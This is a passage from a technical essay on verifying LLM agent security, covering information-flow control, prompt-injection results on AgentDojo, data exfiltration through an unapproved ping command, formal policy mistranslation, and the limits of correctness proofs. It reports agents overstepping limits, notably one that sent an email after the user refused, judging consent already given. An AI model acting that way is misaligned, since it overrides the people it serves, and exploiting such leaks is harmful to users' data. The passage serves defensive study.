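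### Three other designs and their proofs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model reads tool results and chooses its next tool call. To limit label explosion, it puts any result that would make the agent's label stricter into a variable. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a separate model answer a question about them.

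Costa and colleagues prove a property weaker than noninterference, called *explicit secrecy*. It requires that changing the secrets would not change the public data if the agent took the same sequence of steps. The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from *which* steps the agent took, so the agent that chooses between "Hello" and "Hi" would satisfy it. They argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid every public action after the agent had read anything secret. Their proof also assumes that the model is deterministic.

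On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without flow rules, and none succeeded against any agent with them. The rules cut the basic agent's completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES with the same rules completed 52.5% of those tasks.

LLMbda, the language in which Randori is written, comes with the strongest theorem of these systems. Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and Lean has checked the proof. Because models choose words at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an outsider sees under two different secrets. It allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes, but limits how much this can reveal:

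Δ ≤ (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the program fails to finish under each secret, and Δ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 to 1. If the agent fails to finish 4% of the time under one secret and 6% under the other, Δ is at most 0.05. If it always finishes, Δ is zero. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't create a new way for secrets to leak.

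The theorems treat data sources as part of the program, but real databases and mail servers are outside it. The developer still has to label those sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, move the check to before the program runs. Their agent writes code in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities the value holds. As in Hardy's proposal, code can't open a file or use the network without the right capability. Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent may transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. For example, the agent can count the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects the program if the counting function could also send the contract somewhere.

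Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 attempts each to extract secrets from a software project, some through hidden instructions and some through the user's own request. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Machine-checked proofs exist for the core of the type system, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that the restricted version of Scala they give to agents provides the intended guarantees. They leave leaks through timing out of scope, and they acknowledge that an agent may perform only safe operations and still produce wrong results.

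### Exceptions and the people who set labels

Strict flow rules block so much legitimate work that every practical system needs exceptions. FIDES can make an exception for answers that carry little information. A yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email conveys one bit, and a choice among *n* options conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, which is too little to carry an injected instruction. But limiting the information in an answer doesn't limit its consequences. If the question is whether a customer's photo shows a broken mixer, one bit decides whether the shop pays $180.

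Both attacks that succeeded against Randori relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the rules block the attack but also block payment of a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks beyond what information-flow control can handle, because blocking only the malicious payment would require judging what the text says.

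People also decide what counts as trusted. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that ranks content by its author's role in a project and by whether a maintainer, someone who runs the project, has approved it. Projects can let maintainers approve a comment with a thumbs-up. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts from it counts as approved. The system also treats everything in a private repository as approved, so a stranger's bug report becomes trusted when an employee pastes it there. The system could hide a stranger's public issue from the agent, but it doesn't yet enforce secrecy labels, so GitHub Next warns that it can't prevent leaks between repositories.

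Rules about where data may go need equal care. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that needed approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. An attacker could leak a secret by putting it in the address given to `ping`, because looking up an address sends it to outside servers.

Some policies also treat a trusted context as evidence that the user intended the action. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel allows any message that the agent produced from trusted data alone, even if some channel members aren't permitted to read it. This stops an attacker from triggering a disclosure, but the agent can still make one through carelessness. In an example from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the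 agent moves a clashing meeting and discloses the appointment to a colleague. Because no outsider wrote any of that data, an email tool with the same policy would let the message through. A rule that always checked the readers would block it.

### Trusted data and a wrong refund

FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, but the user of a shop's service agent is often a customer. If the shop labels customers' messages as trusted, a customer who falsely reports a broken coffee grinder passes the check. If it labels them as untrusted, a strict rule blocks every refund customers request. The shop will probably make an exception that allows some of these refunds, and its losses will then depend on what the exception allows.

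Suppose instead that no customer is involved in the conversation. An employee has inspected the returned kettle from order 7802 and asks the agent to refund it. The agent looks up the order and proposes:

`issue_refund(order_id="7802", amount=240)`

The employee's request is trusted, the order number comes from that request, and the amount comes straight from the order database. The money goes to the buyer, and no outsider's text has influenced the refund. The refund is also under the $500 limit, no larger than the order total, and preceded by a lookup. But the agent has read the wrong field. It refunds the order total of $240 when the kettle cost $60, so the shop overpays by $180.

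A stricter flow rule would not help. The kettle's price and the order total come from the same record and have the same labels, so any policy based only on labels must allow both amounts or block both.

The same kind of error appears in the tests of FIDES. In one banking task, the agent must change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. It needed the description to judge the payment, but the description was untrusted and hidden in a variable. The rules would have blocked the password change if the agent had read the description.

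Trusted records can be false as well. A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the issuer made a mistake. Suppose the customer paid $45 for the kettle with a coupon that the shop's database never recorded. The shop could prevent the $240 refund by redesigning the refund tool to take an item number and look up the price itself, but the tool would still refund this customer $60 instead of $45.

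## Whether the formal rule says what people meant

A correct monitor with accurate records can still enforce the wrong rule. The fifth premise of the safety argument is that the formal rules match the intentions of the people who wanted them. The *specification gap* is the difference between the rules and those intentions.

Proving a monitor correct shows that every call that runs satisfies the policy, but the proof takes the policy as given and does not show that it matches what people meant. If someone at the shop types 5000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the same proof establishes that no refund exceeds $5,000.

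Missing rules are harder to spot than wrong numbers. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language whose enforcement core has proofs in Lean. In its main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The monitor enforced every version of the policy correctly, but the original version let the agent send Alice any text labelled public, including text unrelated to the report. Requiring the text to come from the tool that removes private fields helped, but the agent could still run an attacker's text through that tool and send the result. A further rule about where the tool's input came from stopped this.

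### When an English rule and a formal rule agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation. Let *N*(*s*, *c*) be the decision that the English rule implies for a call *c* in state *s*, and let *P*(*s*, *c*) be the formal policy's decision. The translation is correct if and only if

*P*(*s*, *c*) = *N*(*s*, *c*) for every call *c* and every state *s* that the deployment can reach.

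The agent can do harm if *P* allows a call that *N* forbids. If *P* instead forbids a call that *N* allows, a customer with a valid claim doesn't get a refund, as when AWS's example rule refuses one of exactly $500.

A program can compute *P*, but somebody has to work out *N* by interpreting a sentence. "Refunds within 90 days" doesn't specify when the 90 days begin. The coffee machine qualifies for a refund if the shop counts from delivery but not if it counts from purchase, so *N* has no single value until someone at the shop chooses between them.

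"Sensitive" is harder to capture in a formal rule. Suppose the shop tells its agent not to email sensitive information. An order summary that lists a pregnancy test is harmless in the buyer's own inbox, but perhaps not in one the buyer shares with a parent. Whether the summary is sensitive depends on who reads the inbox and what they already know, and the shop has no record of either.

To write a formal rule, the shop has to replace "sensitive" with conditions that a program can check, such as a list of product categories that no email may mention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the problem of grounding. Whoever writes the list also decides what "sensitive" will mean, so the problem is only partly one of translation.

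The same paper raises but does not answer the questions of whether restricting the English and the policy language could make comparisons between them reliable, and whether a translator could come with a limit on how far its policy diverges from the English. Existing systems typically use a language model's translation without validating it.

Even perfect agreement between *N* and *P* isn't enough if the English rule is incomplete. If nobody at the shop thought about gift cards, *N* and *P* can agree on every call and both allow refunds on cards that customers have already spent. Finding such omissions is a job for hazard analysis.

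### Amazon's drafting loop

AWS combines a language model with automated checks to write policies for its gateway:

1. An administrator describes in English which tools the agent may call, and under what conditions.
2. A language model drafts policies in Cedar.
3. Software generates a schema from the tools' descriptions, and Cedar rejects any draft that refers to a tool or parameter that doesn't exist.
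4. Cedar Analysis, AWS's tool for proving facts about policies, looks for likely mistakes in each draft. Its findings guide corrections.
5. When a developer attaches the policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set together. If it finds an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

AWS gives an example of each main kind of finding:

| Finding | Example |
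|---|---|
| A rule never allows anything | A refund requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum |
| A rule always allows an action | A discount applies to orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 |
| One rule cancels another | A `permit` covers refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but a `forbid` blocks all their refunds under $500 |
| An edit widens access | An exclusion for limited-edition products now applies only above 200 units |

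The analysis is useful because people easily miss errors like these. But it compares a policy only with the tools' schema, other policies and the rules of logic. It doesn't check the model's draft against the administrator's English, so it can find a mistranslation only if the mistake makes the Cedar policy itself look odd.

Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Refund up to $500 within 90 days of purchase, but not sale items or gift cards." The model drafts a `forbid` for orders more than 90 days old, like the one in AWS's example, and this `permit`:

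```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 }
unless {
  context.input.product_types.contains("sale_item") &&
  context.input.product_types.contains("gift_card")
};
```

Suppose the call also lists the order's product types, and the application fills in these and the date from the order record, so the agent can't get them wrong. The policy is still wrong because `&&` means "and", so the exclusion applies only to orders that contain both a sale item and a gift card. A customer could buy a $300 gift card, spend it, and then get the $300 back.

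None of the checks AWS describes would catch this. Every field exists and has the right type. The policy allows some refunds and refuses others. The `forbid` affects only old orders, so it doesn't cancel the `permit`, and there is no earlier version to compare it with.

The model wrote "and" instead of "or", the same mistake as in AWS's example of the Gold and Platinum customer. The analysis can detect the mistake in AWS's example because a customer has only one tier, so requiring both is a contradiction. But an order can contain both a sale item and a gift card, so here the mistake produces an ordinary condition with no contradiction to detect.

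Changing `&&` to `||`, which means "or", may not produce the rule the manager meant either. If a customer buys a kettle and a gift card together and the kettle is faulty, the corrected policy blocks the kettle's refund. The manager's sentence doesn't specify whether the exclusion covers only the gift card or the whole order, but the Cedar policy has to implement one reading, and the manager may never learn that there was a choice.

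### How often translations go wrong

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents' plans. They point out that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, were semantically correct. A verifier that checks an unsafe plan against a wrong formula can report no violation, which they call false assurance.

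Those figures are for 2024 models and come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark that covers three simple domains, including stacking blocks, and compares each translation with a correct one. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training, and the higher is for the best model the researchers trained for the task.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. Their automated checks required a translation to parse, fit the domain, have a valid plan and pass review by a language model critic. The ranges in the table cover prompts with and without a worked example.

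| Model | Problems | Passed automated checks | Agreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | *Planetarium* | 94.4% looked valid | 24.8% equivalent |
| GPT-5.5 | *Planetarium* sample | 98.3–100% | 93.2–98.3% equivalent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Planetarium* sample | 100% | 100% equivalent |
| GPT-5.5 | with time or quantities | 96.7–98.3% | 6.7–13.3% exact match |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with time or quantities | 93.3–100% | 21.7–25.0% exact match |

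Strong models have nearly closed the gap on the simple problems. The low figures for problems with time or quantities are harder to interpret, because a correct translation can fail an exact-match test by expressing the same problem differently. The true share of correct translations is probably well above 25%, but the automated checks can't determine it.

Repairing a translation until it passes such checks can also make it worse. In three domains, including logistics and satellites, GPT-4.1-mini's repairs raised the share of translations that passed from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. AWS's loop also makes corrections based on automated findings. AWS reports that the loop significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures.

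Adding a model as a critic did not solve the problem. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 outputs by hand and compared their judgements with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger critic might well do better.

A different kind of error is to write a formula for a goal that the formal language cannot express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals from employees of a company that tests video games. More than half the goals came from people with no experience of PDDL. Given the domain, PDDL could express only 45 of the goals. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of all the goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the inexpressible ones. This happened much more often with an earlier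 prompt that had no examples of inexpressible goals.

That error might be the most dangerous one for the shop. Suppose the manager asks for a rule against refunds to "customers who are taking advantage of us". No field in the tool call expresses that, but a model might still draft a rule, such as a limit of three refunds a month, and the manager could mistake it for the rule they asked for. These percentages come from planning problems rather than access policies, so they don't predict how often a model gets a Cedar rule wrong.

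### Rules in working agents

Many rules for agents never become formal rules. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. They found 5,017 constraints on those calls and classed 2,943 as semantic, or about the meaning of the content, and 2,074 as syntactic. The programs enforced 78% of the constraints. The rest existed only as requests in a prompt, including 28% of the semantic constraints and 13% of the syntactic ones. Code could have checked those 268 syntactic constraints, which included limits such as a maximum length for a list.

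The researchers judged whether the checks were adequate against a standard that didn't come from the code. One AI agent described what each call was for. Another, which never saw the code, used the description to derive the constraints the call needed, and human reviewers checked the results. The program ran checks both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but only 5.3% of the sites met all their constraints.

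The research agent STORM checks whether a user's topic is appropriate, but the check can approve topics it was meant to reject. STORM prompts a model to answer "Yes." or "No.", and the code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case or refuses to answer, STORM approves the topic.

The 5.3% figure overstates how dangerous these agents are. Of 1,697 unmet constraints, Weng and colleagues found only 114 where the missing check could have blocked or narrowed a path to harm. Those 114 came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which caused problems in live tests. A small code change stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, though 15 of the fixes left some risk.

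An agent can break a safety rule even when the rule is written in clear English. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, tested 402 agent skills from a public marketplace, all of which included safety rules in English. A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The researchers' software turned each rule into a forbidden path through the trace. For "deletions require user confirmation", a violation is any path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. The agent then ran in a sandbox while a language model wrote ordinary user requests and varied them to bring the agent closer to a violation.

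The agent broke at least one safety rule in 120 of the 402 skills. In 46 of those 120, Claude Opus 4.6 had rated every rule as well written, so a favourable review of the text can't replace a test. That share would be more informative alongside the same figure for the 282 skills that passed.

One skill required the agent to ask for a "yes" before sending an email. The agent showed a summary, the user refused, and the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already confirmed by supplying the subject and body. The rule didn't define what counts as confirmation or what should follow a refusal. Another skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but its script asked for confirmation in a terminal that the agent didn't have and treated the missing answer as consent. The skill also included a general command that could unlock the door without asking.

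Li and colleagues recommend writing each rule as a condition that a program can check, such as a required flag or a confirmation from a fixed list of words. In their own method, a language model turns each English rule into such a condition before the software looks for violations, so some of the 120 violations may reflect the model's interpretation of a rule rather than what the rule's author meant. Some of the "ordinary" requests also contained pressure or unverified claims, such as "My wife already said yes."

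### A proof about an empty list

A specification can be wrong even when a system has been fully proved to meet it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They assume that the language model may output any action, and use Dafny to prove that the framework still lets through only permitted effects. One of their rules requires every file the agent reads to be inside its workspace.

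Language models write most of the formal description, starting from a template whose fields record the agent's effects. Moon and Varshney worried that a model might produce a specification that any program would satisfy, so they added three checks. The draft must be well formed, and the proof must fail both when software removes its central assumption and when a model inserts a plausible error.

They ran this process on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. The template had no fields for the second agent's effects. When the model writing the specification could see that agent's code, it recognised the mismatch and left the corresponding field of the template empty. The safety rule had the form

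for every *x* in *F*, *x* is permitted,

where *F* is the set of recorded effects. Since nothing ever entered *F*, the rule was true of every run. All three checks passed and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing monitored the effect that the rule should have covered. It is as if the shop had proved that every refund in its log was under $500, while the agent's refunds never reached the log.

When the model couldn't see the code, it used an existing field as a stand-in, so the rule had something to apply to. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that each field can be non-empty in some run. This would catch an empty log, but not one that records refunds to cards and omits refunds to gift cards.

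### Why formal rules are still worth writing

A developer might reasonably have a capable model read the English policy and judge each call, since a model can at least take into account who might open an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policies have three advantages over such judgements: people can trace a decision to a stated rule, tools can analyse the rules, and developers can tighten a policy without losing earlier restrictions.

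The faulty gift-card policy is a good test of this reply. For a recent refund under $500, its decision depends on only two facts about the order, so four cases cover everything:

| Gift card in order | Sale item in order | Manager wants | Policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refund | refund |
| yes | no | refuse | refund |
| no | yes | refuse | refund |
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse |

The manager can fill in the third column without reading any Cedar, and the error then appears in two of the four rows. The manager may also think to ask about the kettle while working through the cases. No such table exists for a model that judges each call from the whole conversation, because any change in the customer's wording might change the decision.

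Checking cases is also safer than only reading the rule. Auditors without a technical background can probably understand AWS's discount policy, as AWS suggests, but the limited-edition edit shows how easily a short rule can mislead a careful reader.

If two people separately translate the manager's sentence into Cedar, Cedar Analysis can check whether their versions allow the same requests. A difference would reveal either a mistake in translation or an ambiguity in the English. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rule says what the manager meant, since both people may have misread the sentence in the same way.

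Once the shop finds the error, it can add a `forbid` policy for gift cards. In Cedar, a `forbid` policy can only remove permissions, so the fix can't allow a request that was previously denied. Adding a sentence about gift cards to a model's instructions doesn't guarantee this, because it might also change how the model treats other refunds.

Limits on how often an agent may act need more care. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, one permission lets an agent delete file B once, a second lets it delete file A once, and the monitor tries them in that order. Suppose a developer widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, even though that is a legitimate task. It can also delete A again, a mistake the original permissions would have blocked.

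Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In a test on 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that did and none of the other 30. It can certify a revision that raises the limit on emails to Alice from one to two. Every workflow that worked before still works, but the agent can now send her the report twice, which only the person who wanted it sent once can recognise as an error.

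## Whether the call does what its description says

A rule governs only calls, even if it captures exactly what people meant. The sixth premise of the safety argument is that each tool does what its description says, so that a permitted call has the effect people expected when they permitted it. A proof about a monitor can't establish this, because the proof contains a description of the tool, not the tool itself. Computer scientists argued about the same limit in the 1980s, when governments and companies began paying for proofs that programs and chips were correct.

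### The correctness debate

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Officers held off from a counter-attack partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith asks whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm, and argues that it would not:

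1. A computer works from a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves things out. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they miss bicycles.
2. The computer's actions take place in the world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
3. A proof of correctness shows that a program satisfies a specification, but people write both in terms of the same model.
4. The proof therefore doesn't address whether the model fits the world, and no theory yet covers that relationship.

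Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The warning program could have met its specification, because the specification's writer would probably have forgotten the moon too. Simulations have the same weakness, since they are based on the same model. Smith still valued proofs, because programmers who attempt one have to spell out their assumptions, but considered them no substitute for experience with a program in use.

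In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, whose behavior they can learn only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is impossible even in theory.

Ten verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that when he wrote that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and in a later exchange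 with a reader, pointed out that "environment" could mean either the real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection applies only to the first meaning.

Other replies questioned how much the gap matters. Barwise reports that Bevier, Young and a different Smith saw verification as a way to make very accurate predictions, because a physical logic gate behaves almost exactly like its mathematical counterpart. They argued that rejecting all such models would mean rejecting physical science. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation. If a specification is trivially true, every real program satisfies it, so at least one proof about real programs exists. The logic is sound, but such a proof is as useless as the one about the agent whose list of effects was always empty.

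Barwise's own answer is the most helpful for agents. Verification is applied mathematics, so its theorems hold for a real system to the extent that the model fits the system, and people have to judge the fit from evidence. Engineers have very good models of computers but much worse models of a computer's surroundings and users, where Barwise expected most of the trouble to arise. A shop can safely ignore Fetzer's doubts about logic gates, but its agent depends on a payment service, an order database and customers, any of which may do something that nobody modelled.

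Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later came close to Smith's position. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column in which Leveson writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

### Viper and three verified systems

A British defence laboratory designed the Viper microprocessor for uses where a failure could kill people. Its promoters said it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip matched it. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review that NASA commissioned, found that the evidence did not support this claim.

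The designers had described Viper at four levels, from what each instruction does down to the individual logic gates. Cohn (1987), in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, gave a machine-generated proof that the top two levels were equivalent. The proof down to the third level was incomplete. The designers checked the lowest level first by simulation, using test inputs from a hand-written program, and later with an automatic analyser that could not handle one part of the newest version.

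A complete proof would still have left out important behaviour. Viper was meant to halt if its memory failed to respond, but the top-level specification assumed that memory always responded. The specification also defined addition on strings of bits without connecting it to signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't have used it to prove that a Viper program added two signed numbers correctly.

Kershaw, who led the project, conceded in a foreword to the review that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a "proof" of a physical device, and credited Fetzer with the point. Kershaw remained confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests of actual chips. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the dispute as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. But much of Brock and Hunt's criticism did not depend on the meaning of "proof", because some of the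 promised proofs were missing.

Systems with finished proofs are a fairer test of verification. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved core to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. That is good evidence for the proofs, since such protocols are hard to get right, but bugs outside the proved code can still make the whole system fail for its users.

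### What a tool does beyond its description

Moon and Varshney wrote their IronFleet-style proof about the agent framework PocketFlow. Their theorem assumes *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the framework's interface and appears in the formal model. They also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and a small piece of unverified connecting code, the kind of code where Fonseca's team found most of their bugs.

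The theorem also stops at the framework's edge. It can cover the event "refund $180 on order 7714", but not what the payment service then does. Let *M*(*s*, *c*) be the set of outcomes that a tool's description allows when a call *c* runs in state *s*, and let *T*(*s*, *c*) be the real outcome. A proof can establish that every outcome in *M*(*s*, *c*) is acceptable. For the real outcome to be acceptable, the argument also needs

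*T*(*s*, *c*) ∈ *M*(*s*, *c*) for every call *c* that runs and every state *s* in which it runs.

Evidence for this must come from outside the proof, such as tests, logs and a review of the tool's code. A vaguer description makes the condition easier to meet, because *M* is larger, but makes it harder to prove that every outcome in *M* is acceptable.

Suppose the shop bars `send_email` from writing to any address that changed in the past day, because thieves who take over an account often change its address first. The description of `issue_refund` says that it pays the customer, but not that the payment service also emails a receipt, listing what the customer bought, to the address on the account. The receipt never passes through `send_email`, so the monitor can't stop it from reaching a thief. Soteria, which stops a run when a tool's result contradicts its contract, would not stop this run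 either, because the tool returns "refund complete" as its contract specifies.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling them. A tool's developer can add a `readOnlyHint` to indicate that the tool changes nothing, or a `destructiveHint` to indicate that it may delete or overwrite something. According to *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, MCP's annotations are minimal and optional, and the protocol's guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. An annotation is therefore only the developer's statement about the tool. If an application skips confirmation for every tool marked read-only, a tool wrongly marked that way can delete files without anyone's approval.

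An accurate mark can mislead too. A tool that looks up web pages may change nothing, but its requests can carry private data to another company's server, as the `ping` command did.

The same paper proposes making labels compulsory. Each tool would need labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label could also have the value "unsure", which might prompt a question to the user. This requirement would prevent missing labels, but developers could still fill them in wrongly, so the paper suggests that companies use only trusted vendors or require certification. The shop can check its refund tool more easily by issuing refunds in a test system and recording every outgoing message, which would reveal the receipt.

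### Tools that run code

Testing cannot fully cover a tool that runs arbitrary code, because the next script may do something that no earlier script did. Checking each script in advance is also limited by *Rice's theorem* (1953), which states that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A short argument shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script would ever delete the shop's customer database. Take any program *P* and write this script:

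```
run P, with no access to the database
delete the database
```

The script deletes the database if and only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore determine, for every *P*, whether *P* finishes. That is the halting problem, which Turing proved in 1936 to be unsolvable.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every script, but a checker that can return "can't tell" as well as "safe" or "unsafe" can still be useful. The monitor can block everything except "safe", though this would also block some of the shop's harmless scripts. Developers can also restrict the language, as Odersky and colleagues did with Scala, so that the compiler can check more of what a program may do.

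A third option is to run the script in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no password for the database and no route to it. The tool's description then becomes "anything that is possible inside this sandbox", which is vague but may be enough to show that the script won't destroy the database. This requires that the script can't escape the sandbox. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

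### Starting from losses

Someone who reads the tool descriptions one by one can easily miss the refund receipt. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation, analysts start instead with the losses people want to avoid and then ask how the whole system could cause them, including when every part works as designed. Leveson co-wrote the STPA handbook.

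*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* adapts the method to the calendar agent that disclosed a user's medical appointment to a colleague. The agent can list events, update an event and send an email. The analysis has six steps:

1. *List the people affected.* They include the user and everyone else invited to a meeting.
2. *Turn what they value into losses.* The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely news, so another loss is hearing about a change too late.
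3. *Find behaviour that could cause each loss.* For example, an email might give the private reason for a change.
4. *Choose the losses worth preventing and write requirements.* Emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and everyone invited must hear about a change promptly.
5. *Turn the requirements into rules about tools.* Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to the recipient. Each `update_event` call must be followed by one `send_email` call to every person invited.
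6. *Decide how to enforce each rule.* The system can block an action, require it, allow it without asking or ask the user first.

The problem of tool descriptions recurs in the fifth step, where the requirement was that people hear about the change, but the rule covers only the call to `send_email`. If the message goes to a spam folder, the agent has followed the rule and the loss still occurs. A gate also can't force the agent to make that call, for the same reason that it can't guarantee a confirmation after a payment.

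The researchers described the agent's tools, data labels and rules in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a run in which private data reached an outside email address. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell everyone. This result concerns the Alloy model of `send_email`, so it is what Smith calls relative consistency. They did not build the program that would enforce the rules on real calls, leaving it for later work.

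For the shop, one loss might be that a stranger learns what a customer bought. Asking how that could happen means checking every message the shop sends, whichever tool sends it, and someone who knows the payment service may then remember the receipt. If nobody in the discussion knows about the receipt, the analysis will miss it, just as the designers of the warning system overlooked the moon.

### Allowing for wrong results

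A tool's description also covers what the tool returns, and even a tool that changes nothing can return something false. Smith recounts another American false alarm, in which an operator loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a backup computer. The main computer then failed, the backup took over, and people briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack. The tape presumably passed any format check, since it was made to look like real data.

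*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proposes a gate that accounts for errors in what a tool returns. Most gates check whether the policy allows an action given the record they received, but CAGE checks whether the policy would allow it for *every* record within a stated range of that one. Within this range, a small number of labels, usually one, may be wrong, and the numbers may be off by up to ε.

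In their example, an agent receives a risk score of 0.46, labelled as coming from a credit check, and proposes to approve a transaction. The policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The label may be out of date, so the score might really have come from the sanctions screen, and the correct score may be up to 0.10 higher. CAGE tests the worst score for each possible source:

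| What might be wrong | Source | Score | Limit | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | credit check | 0.46 | 0.60 | yes |
| the score | credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | yes |
| the label | sanctions screen | 0.46 | 0.52 | yes |
| both | sanctions screen | 0.56 | 0.52 | no |

CAGE sends the transaction to a person instead of approving it. A gate that tested separately for a wrong score and a wrong label would have approved it.

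To see how many scores this affects, let *q* be the limit for the stated source, *q* − Δ the stricter limit for the other source, and *x* the score. The test for a wrong score passes if *x* ≤ *q* − ε, and the test for a wrong label passes if *x* ≤ *q* − Δ. Both errors together are harmless only if *x* ≤ *q* − Δ − ε. The separate tests therefore miss the danger whenever

*q* − Δ − ε < *x* ≤ min(*q* − ε, *q* − Δ).

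This interval has length min(Δ, ε). With *q* = 0.60, Δ = 0.08 and ε = 0.10, it runs from just above 0.42 to 0.50. CAGE approves nothing above 0.42, whereas an ordinary gate would approve scores up to 0.60, so the protection means fewer approvals. On ordinary traffic, the version of CAGE for written policies decided 57% of cases in a set of card transactions and 46% in a set of computer monitoring data without a person. The versions for policies that exist only as labelled examples decided between 2% and 14%. Those versions also certify a trained model of the policy, which may be wrong.

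One test used 6,032 card transactions that were acceptable as received but unacceptable somewhere within the range. An ordinary gate allowed all of them and CAGE for written policies allowed none, but both results follow from how Delattre and colleagues defined the set. The results for language models are more informative. A model with 32 billion parameters allowed 92% of the transactions when it judged them as received. A judge that was told about the possible errors still allowed 44% on average, though this varied very widely.

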